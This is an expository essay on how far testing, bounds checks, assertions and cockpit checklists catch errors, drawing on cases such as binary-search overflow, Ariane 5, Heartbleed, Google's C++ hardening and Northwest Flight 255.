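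A small test could have exposed the overflow. With 8-bit integers, whose largest value is 127, an array of 65 elements is enough to make the same algorithm overflow. Meyer mentions a similar possibility in languages that let an array's positions start at any number, where even a small array can have positions high enough to overflow. But a tester would think of either method only after suspecting that the integers might overflow, and a programmer with that suspicion would probably have written the line differently.

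### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should raise a programmer's confidence depends on two numbers. Let c be the chance, before testing, that the program is right. Let d be the chance that the tests expose a fault if the program is wrong. If the tests themselves are sound, a correct program always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a program is right, given that it has passed, is:

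c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d))

The table gives the result for several values.

| Chance of being right before testing (c) | After a pass, d = 0.2 | After a pass, d = 0.8 | After a pass, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

If a program has an even chance of being right, passing tests that expose four in five faulty programs raises that chance to 83%. If the tests expose only one in five, as they might when the tester shares the author's misconception, the chance rises only to 56%. The top row starts from the chance that a programmer who makes one error per 100 lines will write a 200-line module correctly. Such a module is still more likely to be wrong than right after it passes the better tests (d = 0.8).

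Overconfidence distorts the starting estimate in this calculation. Panko's students who worked alone put their chance of being right at 82% on average. Passing tests with d = 0.8 would have raised that estimate to 96%. If the starting estimate is their actual success rate of 14%, passing the same tests raises it to about 45%.

Programmers can estimate d through mutation testing, which means deliberately adding faults to a program and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests catch 160 of 200 such faults, d is about 0.8 for faults of that kind. Mutation testing tools mostly make small changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. These resemble slips more than mistakes, so the estimate is probably too high for faults that come from a false belief.

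Adding more tests helps only if they can catch faults the earlier ones missed. If passing the first set of tests raises the chance that the program is correct from 50% to 83%, passing a second set that is just as good but misses different faults would raise it to 96%. A second set that misses the same faults would leave it at 83%, however many tests it contained. This is a reason to have somebody else write some of the tests, preferably from the specification and without reading the code.

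### How reliable testing can show a program to be

For large programs, it is often more useful to ask how often the code fails than whether it contains any fault, and testing can answer that more directly. Suppose a program fails on a proportion p of its runs. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 3/n of its runs. The bound is 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

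The rule assumes that each kind of input comes up as often in testing as in real use, that the runs are independent, that the oracle detects every failure, and that nobody changes the program. A million correct searches of small arrays would have met the required count without showing whether the program worked on arrays of a billion elements. The rule also gives little protection against attackers, because they look for the rare inputs that cause failures. Fixing a fault after a failed test creates a new program, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

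Even when all the assumptions hold, the most critical systems need an impractical number of runs. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, applied to hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on 1,000 machines. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours would take only 30,000 hours, or less than two weeks on 100 machines.

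Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected both. The first uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults. These models still need too much testing. If the longest gap so far is 1,000 hours, predicting one of a billion hours means assuming the trend holds for gaps a million times longer than any observed.

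The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and compare the versions' outputs while they run. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same input once in ten billion. But separate teams can make the same mistake, as Bentley and Bloch did (although Bloch had learned from Bentley). Checking that the failures are independent would take about 30 billion runs of the two versions together, which is no easier than testing a single program to the same standard.

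Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a tester should believe after a long run without failures. If the tester starts with no strong view of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another s hours without one is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours, it has a 99% chance of surviving ten more hours but a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. A tester who is nearly certain afterwards that the program will run for a billion hours must have been nearly certain before the test began.

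Those other reasons might include a good development process, the record of similar products or a mathematical proof. They usually depend on somebody's judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important, because people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. Even a small doubt matters a great deal when the claimed failure rate is very low. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a safety system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, but has no idea how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, the system fails every time if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure on the next use could be as high as about 1%.

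The argument is that nobody can demonstrate extreme reliability by testing software before it goes into use, although software that reliable may exist. Safety engineers broadly accept this argument. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of system, although another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

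### Failures that simple tests would have caught

Most software does not need to run for a billion hours, and many of its failures come from code that nobody has tested. Yuan and colleagues studied five systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Their developers already used automated tests, bug-finding tools and deliberately injected errors. The researchers randomly sampled 198 serious failures and traced each one through the user's report, the developers' discussion and the code. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost data or could not use the system normally.

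In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the program had detected a fairly minor problem, but its code for handling that problem was faulty. Sometimes this code was nearly empty. In one case, it contained only a "TODO" comment and a line to record the event, and a rare restart left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. Trivial errors of this kind accounted for 35% of the catastrophic failures. In a further 23%, recognising the fault would have taken some knowledge of the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple tests of error-handling code would have caught the faults in both groups, which together account for 58% of the catastrophic failures.

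With only 48 catastrophic failures, sampling error alone means that share could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. The researchers also knew what had gone wrong before they judged how easy it would have been to catch. They found that unit tests, which run small parts of a program separately, could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures. But 77% of the 198 failures needed at least two events to trigger them, and in most of those cases the events had to occur in a particular order. Writing a test for a known sequence is much easier than guessing the sequence in advance. Testing error handling is more practical, because developers can find every error handler in their code and write a test that triggers it.

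The study cannot show how useful the existing tests were, because it covers only failures that reached users, not faults the tests had caught earlier. If the tests worked well on the rest of the code, we would expect untested error handlers to account for a high share of these failures.

Running every line is also a low standard. A single search of a ten-element array runs the faulty line in binary search, usually several times, and gets the right answer. Nor does running every line reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. Among the 200 surviving errors that Glass examined, the largest group, with 60 reports, was missing logic, such as an omitted condition or a value that was not reset after use. He allowed one error to count in several categories, so this group may overlap with others. One of the programmers who analysed these problems blamed "insufficient brain power applied during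 design". If the same person writes the tests by looking at the code, they will probably leave out the missing case again. Glass recommended tests based on a comprehensive specification, along with reviews by colleagues. Both projects he studied date from before 1981.

### Whether it helps to write the tests first

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test that fails, then writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and starts again, often in cycles of a few minutes. Writing the test first makes the programmer decide what the output should be before seeing what the program produces. The expected output is still not independent of the code, because the same person writes both.

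The most favourable results come from companies. In *Realizing Quality Improvement Through Test Driven Development* (2008), Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues compared four teams that used test-driven development, one at IBM and three at Microsoft, with similar projects that did not. The four teams' products had 40% to 90% fewer pre-release defects for their size, and the teams estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. The study did not assign teams at random, so some of the difference may reflect more careful teams or easier projects.

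Controlled comparisons have been less encouraging. In an experiment with 24 students, published as *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming* (2005), Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano compared writing tests before the code with writing them afterwards. Students who wrote tests first wrote more of them, but their programs were no better on average. In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2017), Fucci and colleagues analysed 82 pieces of work by 39 professionals. Better quality and productivity were associated with short, steady cycles of work, and the order of tests and code had no important influence.

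These results provide little evidence about the value of testing, because the comparison groups also wrote tests. They suggest that any advantage of test-driven development comes from working in small steps and ending up with more tests. The experiments were also small and used short tasks, so they could have missed a moderate benefit, especially one that appears only when programmers return to the code months later.

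### The flaws that AI tools found in 2026

In 2026, programmers and security researchers became much better at finding faults in software that had already passed its developers' tests. On 13 October, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 security flaws in Windows and its other products. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company fixed 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. The September batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft credits large language models for the number of flaws found.

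The same thing happened across the industry. Between January and mid-November 2026, the organisations that assign public numbers to newly reported flaws recorded more than 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, takes that count from VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws and believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a separate count by Google's threat researchers, in which monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

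These figures are strong evidence that professionally tested software in everyday use still contained many faults. Microsoft has unusually many testers and users, but neither they nor its earlier tools had found these flaws. Security flaws are also the least likely to show up in ordinary use, because exploiting one may require an input that no normal user would enter.

Counts of reported flaws cannot show whether software got worse, because the number found depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist. If a program contains 10,000 flaws and a better tool raises the share found each month from 1% to 2%, the monthly count will double although the program has not changed. Reporting rules also affect the counts, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the increase partly to changes in how organisations report vulnerabilities. A mid-year forecast update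 pointed to roughly 66,000 vulnerabilities, but the actual count had far exceeded that by November.

No one can calculate from these totals what share of faults testing misses, because that would require knowing how many faults developers caught before release and how many nobody has found yet. The totals also don't separate faults in old code from faults in new code. The one flaw in Microsoft's October batch that attackers were already using affects both Windows 10 and Windows 11, which suggests it may have been there for years. Others may have been in code only a few months old.

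Most of the flaws have not yet caused known harm. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026), of VulnCheck, counted 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI tools by mid-2026, and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Across all flaws, the number first known to be exploited in that period was 1.4% of the number published. The similar rates suggest that flaws found by AI tools are about as attractive to attackers as other flaws, although 14 cases are too few to be sure. Garrity warns that evidence of an attack often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the figure for flaws published in 2026 is likely to rise.

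## Bounds checks and assertions: testing assumptions while the program runs

A test before release covers only the inputs that a person chose or a tool generated. Programmers can also put checks inside the program, where they run on whatever input it receives. A bounds check automatically tests whether an index lies inside its array. An assertion states a condition that must hold at a given point in the code, for example that an employee's hours for one week lie between 0 and 168. Like the rules in property-based testing, these checks need only a condition that every correct answer satisfies.

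### One array access

Suppose a program keeps ten temperature readings in an array. Their positions run from 0 to 9, and each reading takes four bytes. If the array starts at memory address 1000, the reading at position i starts at address 1000 + 4i. A programmer who believes the positions run from 1 to 10 asks for position 10. The formula gives 1040, the first address after the end of the array.

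With a bounds check, the program compares the index with the length before it touches the memory:

    if (i >= length) stop with an error
    value = the reading at address start + 4 * i

Here i and the length are both 10, so the program stops. The same comparison can also catch negative positions. If the program treats the index as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative, −1 becomes a very large positive number and fails the test. In *Standard library hardening*, a proposal for C++, Varlamov and Dionne (2025) write the condition for one such access as "idx < size()".

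Java makes this comparison at every array access. If the index is out of range, it raises an exception, an error that gives the index and the length and that another part of the program can catch and handle. C makes no comparison, and the C standard does not define what happens when the index is out of range. Usually the program reads whatever is at address 1040 and treats it as a temperature, or overwrites it if the program is writing. If that memory does not belong to the program, the operating system stops the program with a segmentation fault. The outcome can change with the compiler, its settings or an unrelated edit, so the faulty line may work on the programmer's machine and fail on a customer's.

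A crash is usually the better outcome, because a program that stops at the bad access does less damage and shows the programmer where to look. Suppose the program keeps running instead, and the overwritten memory held a customer's account balance. The program may save the wrong balance, copy it to a backup and print it on a statement before anybody notices. Whoever investigates will probably start with the code for accounts, which is correct, and may never think to look at the temperatures.

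Assertions do the same for assumptions that no compiler can infer. In binary search, an assertion that the midpoint lies between the two ends would have stopped the program at the overflow, and a programmer could have written it without suspecting an overflow. But the assertion would not have failed until somebody searched a large enough array.

### What the checks cost

Programmers have long switched checks on for testing and off for release, mainly to make the released program run faster. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: FreSSH and bounds checking*, Cagney (2002) quotes another programmer's recollection that the computer scientist Tony Hoare compared this to sailors who wear life jackets when practising ashore and leave them at home when they go to sea. One person in the exchange feared that bounds checks would make a program twice as slow. Cagney thought, from memory, that the slowdown was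 more like 10%.

Modern compilers make bounds checking faster by removing checks they can prove redundant. Suppose a loop adds up an array, with i running from 0 to one less than the length. The loop's own condition already keeps i within bounds, so the compiler leaves out the check. If the loop runs up to another number n, the compiler can sometimes compare n with the length once, before the loop starts, instead of checking i on every pass. If the program reads the index from a file, the compiler can't prove that it is within bounds and has to keep the check.

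The remaining checks take little time because they nearly always give the same result. A modern processor guesses the result of a comparison and keeps working before it has the answer. In *How much does Rust's bounds checking actually cost?*, Hasnain quotes engineers at the software company Readyset who found the slowdown negligible in a large application. They suspected that this guessing and the compiler's removal of checks explained why.

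A programmer can also remove checks by hand, after reasoning that an index can never be out of range. Jerry Leichter's *It's all K&R's fault* (2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, describes how he did this in a heavily used hash table (a structure for looking items up quickly). He later doubted his proof and put the checks back, and a test run exposed an unusual case in which the index went out of bounds. He fixed it and left the checks in. They never took enough time to show up when he measured where the program spent its time. A compiler also relies on a proof to remove a check, but it applies fixed rules to the program's text and keeps the check whenever the proof fails.

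### Google's bounds checks in C++

The largest published measurement comes from Google, whose servers run hundreds of millions of lines of C++. Like C, C++ traditionally leaves out bounds checks. Google's engineers switched to a version of the C++ standard library that includes them. The library supplies common structures such as lists and strings. The engineers had a strong reason to try the switch, since out-of-bounds accesses made up 40% of the memory-safety flaws that attackers were known to have exploited over about a decade.

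Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the checks reduced performance by 0.30% on average. They exposed more than 1,000 bugs, including several that had been in the code for over ten years, and the rate of segmentation faults fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's security staff attacked its systems. Yasuda (2025) recalls in *Safety at Scale* that the engineers had expected the checks to slow programs too much for everyday use. They also had to persuade other teams to accept a risk of more crashes, because an invalid access that had caused trouble only occasionally would now stop the program every time.

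The engineers therefore introduced the checks in stages, enabling them in late 2022 only in development, starting with tests. They then ran the checked library in systems that did not yet serve users, which gave developers time to fix the bugs this exposed and let the engineers measure the library's speed. Next they tried it on a few live services, and in 2024 they extended it to products such as Search, Gmail and Maps.

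At the testing stage alone, the engineers found hundreds of bugs in the code and the tests. Many of those tests had presumably been passing because reading past the end of an array had not changed the output the tests compared. With the checks added, a test could fail on such a read even if its output was correct. Yasuda says that each later stage, including live use, exposed many more bugs, so neither the tests nor the trial systems had found them all.

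A 0.30% overhead is small for one program but not for Google, where it means about 300 extra machines for every 100,000. Some cases were also slower than the average. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, quotes the engineers' later account that five services had opted out entirely over reliability or performance, and that programmers had switched off individual checks in only seven places. The engineers found one unnecessary check themselves, and removing it reduced the average overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%.

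These are Google's own before-and-after figures for the same systems. The company had no control group of similar services without the checks, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall in segmentation faults. Yasuda credits a separate set of compile-time checks with a drop of about 20% in crashing workloads. Some of the 30% fall could also come from how crashes are counted, because a program that a bounds check stops may not count as a segmentation fault. Google attributes the fall to fixing the bugs that the checks exposed. The bug count is less open to these doubts, since each bug is a fault that somebody could find in the code. Google's figure of 1,000 to 2,000 new bugs prevented a year is a projection.

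The checks also miss many errors. If a program reads position 3 when it should read position 4, no bounds check will fail, because both positions are inside the array. Varlamov and Dionne left other cases out of their proposal because the library would need too much computation to test them or could not test them at all. For example, when a program passes two markers for the start and end of a stretch of data, the library often cannot check whether both belong to the same list.

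C++26, the next version of the C++ standard, includes their proposal. Dargo (2026) notes in *C++26* that the three main versions of the library already had their own checks, but these differed and programmers could not rely on them everywhere. Varlamov (2026) has since proposed adding more checks.

### Rust and C++ at Android

Rust, a newer language than C++, checks array indexes by default. Its compiler also rejects programs that break certain rules about memory. For instance, if one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part may hold a reference to it at the same time. Rules like this prevent a program from using memory it has already freed, an error that a bounds check would not detect.

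*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares the languages in Google's Android operating system. Developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker might use to read or corrupt memory, in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

A rate calculated from a single case is very uncertain. If such flaws occur at random, one case in five million lines is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which would still be some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The age of the code matters more, because much of the Rust code is only a few years old and attackers and researchers have had less time to search it. But even if they had found only one in 100 of its flaws, the rate would be 20 per million, a fiftieth of the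 figure for C and C++.

The figure for C and C++, one memory-safety vulnerability per 1,000 lines, also needs some caution. It is surprisingly high, because the figures from Colorado State University and eWeek for released software range from 0.15 to 2 defects of every kind per 1,000 lines. Either Android's older code had unusually many faults or the counts use different definitions.

Vander Stoep reports that many of Android's developers write both Rust and C++, which is some evidence against the explanation that better programmers choose Rust. The team had to withdraw recent medium and large Rust changes by Google's own Android developers about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust. If the same people do better work in one language than in the other, their general skill cannot be the reason, though they might still choose Rust for easier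 jobs or take more care over it. The overlap is weaker evidence about the vulnerability rates, because the figure for C and C++ is historical and includes code by people who may never have written Rust.

The comparison cannot show how much bounds checks contributed, since Rust's compile-time rules prevent many of the other flaws. The near-miss is more informative. The flaw was in an image-handling component, in a block marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot verify, such as using raw memory addresses. It allowed a write past the end of a piece of memory. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. At the historical rate for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, and developers had found one.

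As a further safeguard, Android places inaccessible regions of memory after large blocks, so a write that runs past the end of a block crashes the program. This made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped developers notice it before release. But the crash report did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed their response.

### The conversion that engineers left unprotected

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. The active unit and its backup ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

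The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum value of 32,767. During the flight the number exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an error. The code had no protection for that case, so the backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read the data as flight measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, turning the rocket so sharply that air pressure tore it apart.

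Engineers had considered this kind of error years before, when they analysed the conversions and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected only four, because the computer was not supposed to use more than 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three had either physical limits or a large margin of safety. That was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

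Leaving the variables unprotected was a mistake rather than a slip, and partners at several contractual levels agreed to it. The Board found no evidence that anybody had used trajectory data to analyse these variables, and the partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The code did not include the reason for leaving the variables unprotected, so later readers had no prompt to check whether it still applied.

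The Board says that testing the unit with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would also have exposed the error. Nobody ran this test, because the trajectory was not in the specification, and the simulations of the whole flight used software in place of the units.

### The missing length check in OpenSSL

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL supports a "heartbeat" message, which one computer sends to another to check that their connection still works. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. The faulty versions used the stated length without checking it. If the sender supplied one byte but gave its length as 64,000 bytes, they returned that byte along with roughly 64,000 bytes of whatever was next in memory.

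OpenSSL (2014) describes the cause as "a missing bounds check". CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* warned that an attacker could send the message repeatedly and collect a new piece of memory each time, possibly including passwords and secret keys. Nothing crashed, and honest senders got correct replies, so ordinary use did not reveal the problem.

The repair, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), compares the stated length with the size of the message that arrived. If the message is too short, OpenSSL discards it and keeps running. An automatic bounds check on the array would have been weaker, because programs often reuse one large block of memory for many messages. A read that stays inside the block passes the automatic check even if it returns data left by an earlier message. To write the stronger check, a programmer had to know that the read should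 be limited to the length of the message rather than the block.

Programmers still leave out bounds checks. In March 2026 Google fixed an Android flaw in a graphics component for 235 Qualcomm chipsets, which attackers were apparently already using. TechRadar's *Google patches 129 Android security flaws* (2026) quotes Qualcomm's explanation that the software added users' data "without checking available buffer space".

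### Stopping or continuing after an error

On Ariane 5, the unit that tracked the rocket's orientation detected the error, but the rocket was lost because the specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. A software fault affects identical units in the same way, so the backup had already failed when the main computer tried to switch to it. Restarting the unit was not possible because it could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight.

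The calculation that failed was no longer needed by then. It aligned the unit before launch, and it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because Ariane 4 had needed it in case of a late pause in the countdown. If the program had ignored the overflow, the rocket would probably have flown on normally. But ignoring errors is not a good general rule, because an overflow in the orientation itself could have sent the rocket off course. The Board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimate of the orientation, and said designers should confine the effects of errors. Here, the program could have stopped the alignment function and left the rest of the unit running.

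Stopping does less harm in a web service, because another machine can usually take over and a user can try again. But an attacker who finds an input that triggers the check can send it repeatedly and keep the service down. An outage is usually better than leaking passwords to the attacker, but OpenSSL now avoids both by rejecting only the bad message.

C++26 has "contracts", which are assertions about what a function needs and what it guarantees. Programmers can let whoever builds the program choose what happens when one fails. think-cell's *Trip Report* lists four settings for this choice.

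| Setting | Does the program test the condition? | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | No | The program continues |
| observe | Yes | The program runs an error handler, then continues |
| enforce | Yes | The program runs an error handler, then stops |
| quick_enforce | Yes | The program stops at once |

The "observe" setting is useful for trying out a new assertion on a live system, because a wrong assertion will produce a report but no outage. It is risky for a bounds check because, under Varlamov and Dionne's rules, if the handler returns and the program continues, the result is undefined, just as it would be without the check.

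Contracts delayed the C++26 standard. It failed its first approval ballot, and most of the objections concerned contracts, according to Sutter (2026) in *C++26 is done (again)!*. In November 2026 the committee kept contracts but added a label that lets a programmer require the program to enforce a particular contract whatever the setting. The committee voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send the revised standard to a second ballot.

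A program can also substitute a default value and continue, but this may hide the error. Suppose three sensors read 20, 21 and 19 degrees, a fourth fails, and the program records its reading as 0. The average drops from 20 degrees to 15, and nothing in the result shows why. If the program marks the reading as missing instead, it can calculate the right average and report that a sensor needs repair. Varlamov and Dionne consider a similar idea for arrays, in which an out-of-range request returns the last element. They reject it as well-defined but not especially useful.

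Programmers need to test how a program responds to a failed check, whatever that response is. Most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied began with an error that the program had detected but handled badly.

### Whether assertions go with fewer faults

*Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) studied two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically. Relative to their size, files with more assertions had fewer faults, and the assertions had found a large share of the faults in the components' bug database. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo and colleagues, 2015) examined a large collection of C and C++ programs and found fewer defects in functions that contained assertions.

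Neither study assigned assertions at random. A programmer who understands a piece of code well can write assertions for it more easily, and would probably make fewer errors in it anyway. The faults that assertions found at Microsoft are more direct evidence that assertions are useful, although another check might have found the same faults later.

Assertions can be wrong. If a programmer asserts that every order contains at least one item, and the shop later lets customers save empty orders, the assertion will stop a program that is working correctly. A less obvious fault occurs when an assertion does some of the program's work. Suppose an assertion removes a file and checks that the removal succeeded. If the release version leaves out assertions, it will not remove the file, and tests of the development version will not reveal the fault. Assertions should therefore only inspect values, and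 programmers should test the version they intend to release.

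## Checklists in the cockpit

A pilot's checklist, like a bounds check in a program, compares the state of a machine with what it should be. The program runs its bounds checks whether or not anyone thinks they are necessary, but the crew have to remember to start the checklist, read every item and look at the controls.

On 30 October 1935, Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. The crash killed Major Ployer Hill, the Army test pilot at the controls, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot. The crew had not released a lock that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. By the usual account, Army pilots then wrote checklists for the aircraft, because pilots as experienced as Hill and Tower did not need more training.

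The claim in many retellings that this was the first pilot's checklist is doubtful, although the evidence for an earlier one is also weak. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) state that US Air Service aircraft had checklists in 1920, but the document they cite is a set of general rules for flying fields. The story also doesn't prove that checklists work, because after such a crash pilots would probably have remembered that particular lock without a list.

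### Two kinds of checklist

With a read-do checklist, one pilot reads an item, such as "flaps". The other moves the flap lever to the right position and announces the setting, and only then does the first pilot read the next item. (Flaps extend from the back of the wing, and slats from the front, to give enough lift at low speed.)

With a do-then-verify checklist, the crew sets up the aircraft from memory, working across the panels in a fixed order that pilots call a flow. Then one pilot reads each item from the card, both pilots look at the control or gauge, and the other pilot replies with the setting. The list usually covers only the most critical items in the flow.

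For normal flying, most airlines use do-then-verify lists or a mixture of do-then-verify and read-do lists. Emergency lists are mostly read-do, which makes sense because crews rarely carry out those procedures and have no well-practised routine to rely on.

A do-then-verify list gives the crew two chances to catch an omission. If they forget the flaps during the flow, they can still notice when they reach "flaps" on the list. With a read-do list, a reader who loses their place and skips that line leaves the flaps unset, and no later step reveals it.

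Degani and Wiener quote an estimate from research on nuclear power plants that people omit about one item in 100 from a list they can't tick off, and three in 1,000 from one they can. Paper cockpit checklists normally can't be ticked off. Suppose crews also forget one item in 100 when they work from memory, and the two kinds of omission are independent. A read-do list would then leave one item in 100 undone, and a do-then-verify list one in 10,000. For 30 items, the chance of leaving at least one undone would be 26% with a read-do list and 0.3% with a do-then-verify list.

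Much of this advantage disappears if pilots answer without looking. Suppose a pilot gives the standard reply from habit on one item in five. Omissions on those items go unnoticed, so the crew leave about one item in 480 undone. That is about five times better than the read-do list, instead of 100 times better.

### Northwest Airlines Flight 255

On the evening of 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. It hit a light pole about half a mile beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that with the right settings the aircraft would have cleared the pole by about 600 feet.

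The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) describes a crew that took off without carrying out the Taxi checklist, which included the flaps. They had gone through the Before Start checklist as a ground vehicle pushed the aircraft back from the gate. Under the airline's rules, the captain then had to call for the Taxi checklist, and the first officer had to ask about it if the call was late. But the airport had just changed the direction of its take-offs, so the first officer listened to a new broadcast of airport information and then checked whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway. The captain missed a turn, and a controller gave them a new route. They took off about ten minutes after starting to taxi.

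Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished this list within a minute or two of moving off. By the time the crew of Flight 255 had dealt with the interruptions, they had passed the places at the airport that would normally have reminded them to start it. This is the same kind of memory lapse as landing without clearance after a late change of radio frequency. The first officer might also have put off setting the flaps until he knew which runway they would use, but the Board could not establish this.

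The MD-82 had a warning system that should have sounded when the crew increased power for take-off with the flaps retracted. It had worked earlier that evening but had lost electrical power by the time the plane left Detroit. Investigators traced the loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. They could not tell whether the breaker had been opened by someone, had tripped, or had looked closed but not conducted electricity. The Before Start checklist included an inspection of the circuit breakers, which the first officer finished within two seconds. A longer look might not have helped, because the breaker could have failed after the inspection or without any visible sign.

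The airline had also removed a second check that might have caught the omission. Republic Airlines, which operated the aircraft before Northwest bought the company, had moved "flaps" from the Before Takeoff checklist to the Taxi checklist so that crews would have less to do just before take-off. It kept the item on both lists during the change, then deleted it from the Before Takeoff list in December 1986, eight months before the crash. Nobody can know whether the second list would have led the crew to notice the flaps, since they would still have had to read it and look.

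Two Northwest first officers in other aircraft said they saw the flaps extended as Flight 255 passed. The flight data recorder showed that the crew had never moved the flap lever, and damage to the wreckage confirmed that the flaps were retracted. It was twilight, and the witnesses may have seen what they usually saw on an aircraft taking off. Pilots can make the same error when they look at their own controls.

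The Board gave the crew's failure to use the Taxi checklist as the probable cause, and the loss of power to the warning system as a contributing factor.

### Degani and Wiener's findings

Earl Wiener told the inquiry into Flight 255 that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. He and Asaf Degani then watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They did not calculate how often each kind of error occurred, because the reports rarely gave enough detail and voluntary reports are not a representative sample.

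Some pilots recited the list from memory. A few touched the card without picking it up, and one flight engineer kept his card wedged in a crack at the edge of his panel for a whole trip. Others read several items at once and received several answers together. Some pilots replied as soon as they heard an item and looked at the controls only after finishing the list. Degani and Wiener thought these pilots sensed that their replies had not been a proper check.

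Many of the pilots interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and perceived it as being in the right one. When a pilot has found the flap lever in the right place on almost every earlier check, they may not notice at a quick glance that it is in the wrong place.

The crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 did read the checklist in 1988, but their Boeing 727 took off from Dallas–Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted and crashed. On the cockpit recording, the expected reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", came less than a second after the item "flaps". That left little time to look at the lever, the gauge and the light. The take-off warning failed on this aircraft too.

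Airlines disagreed about how much a checklist should cover. For the Boeing 757, one airline's lists had 50 items between engine start and take-off, and another's had 13. Crews can catch more omissions with a longer list, but they may rush it or skip parts. A third airline's lists for starting, taxiing and taking off in one type of DC-9 had 81 items, and its pilots were worried about poor checklist discipline on short routes. Airlines also tended to add an item whenever something went wrong. Degani and Wiener warned that this could make crews take the whole list less seriously.

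They proposed 16 guidelines. The table gives the main ones that concern the list itself and how crews use it.

| Guideline | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Reply with the actual setting, not "checked" or "set" | A vague reply doesn't show what the pilot saw |
| Touch each control while checking it | Pilots may answer from habit |
| Put the most critical items first | The longer a list takes, the likelier an interruption |
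| Finish the Taxi checklist as near the gate as possible | Crews have more to watch for near the runway |
| Repeat critical items that may change before take-off | A new runway may need a different flap setting |
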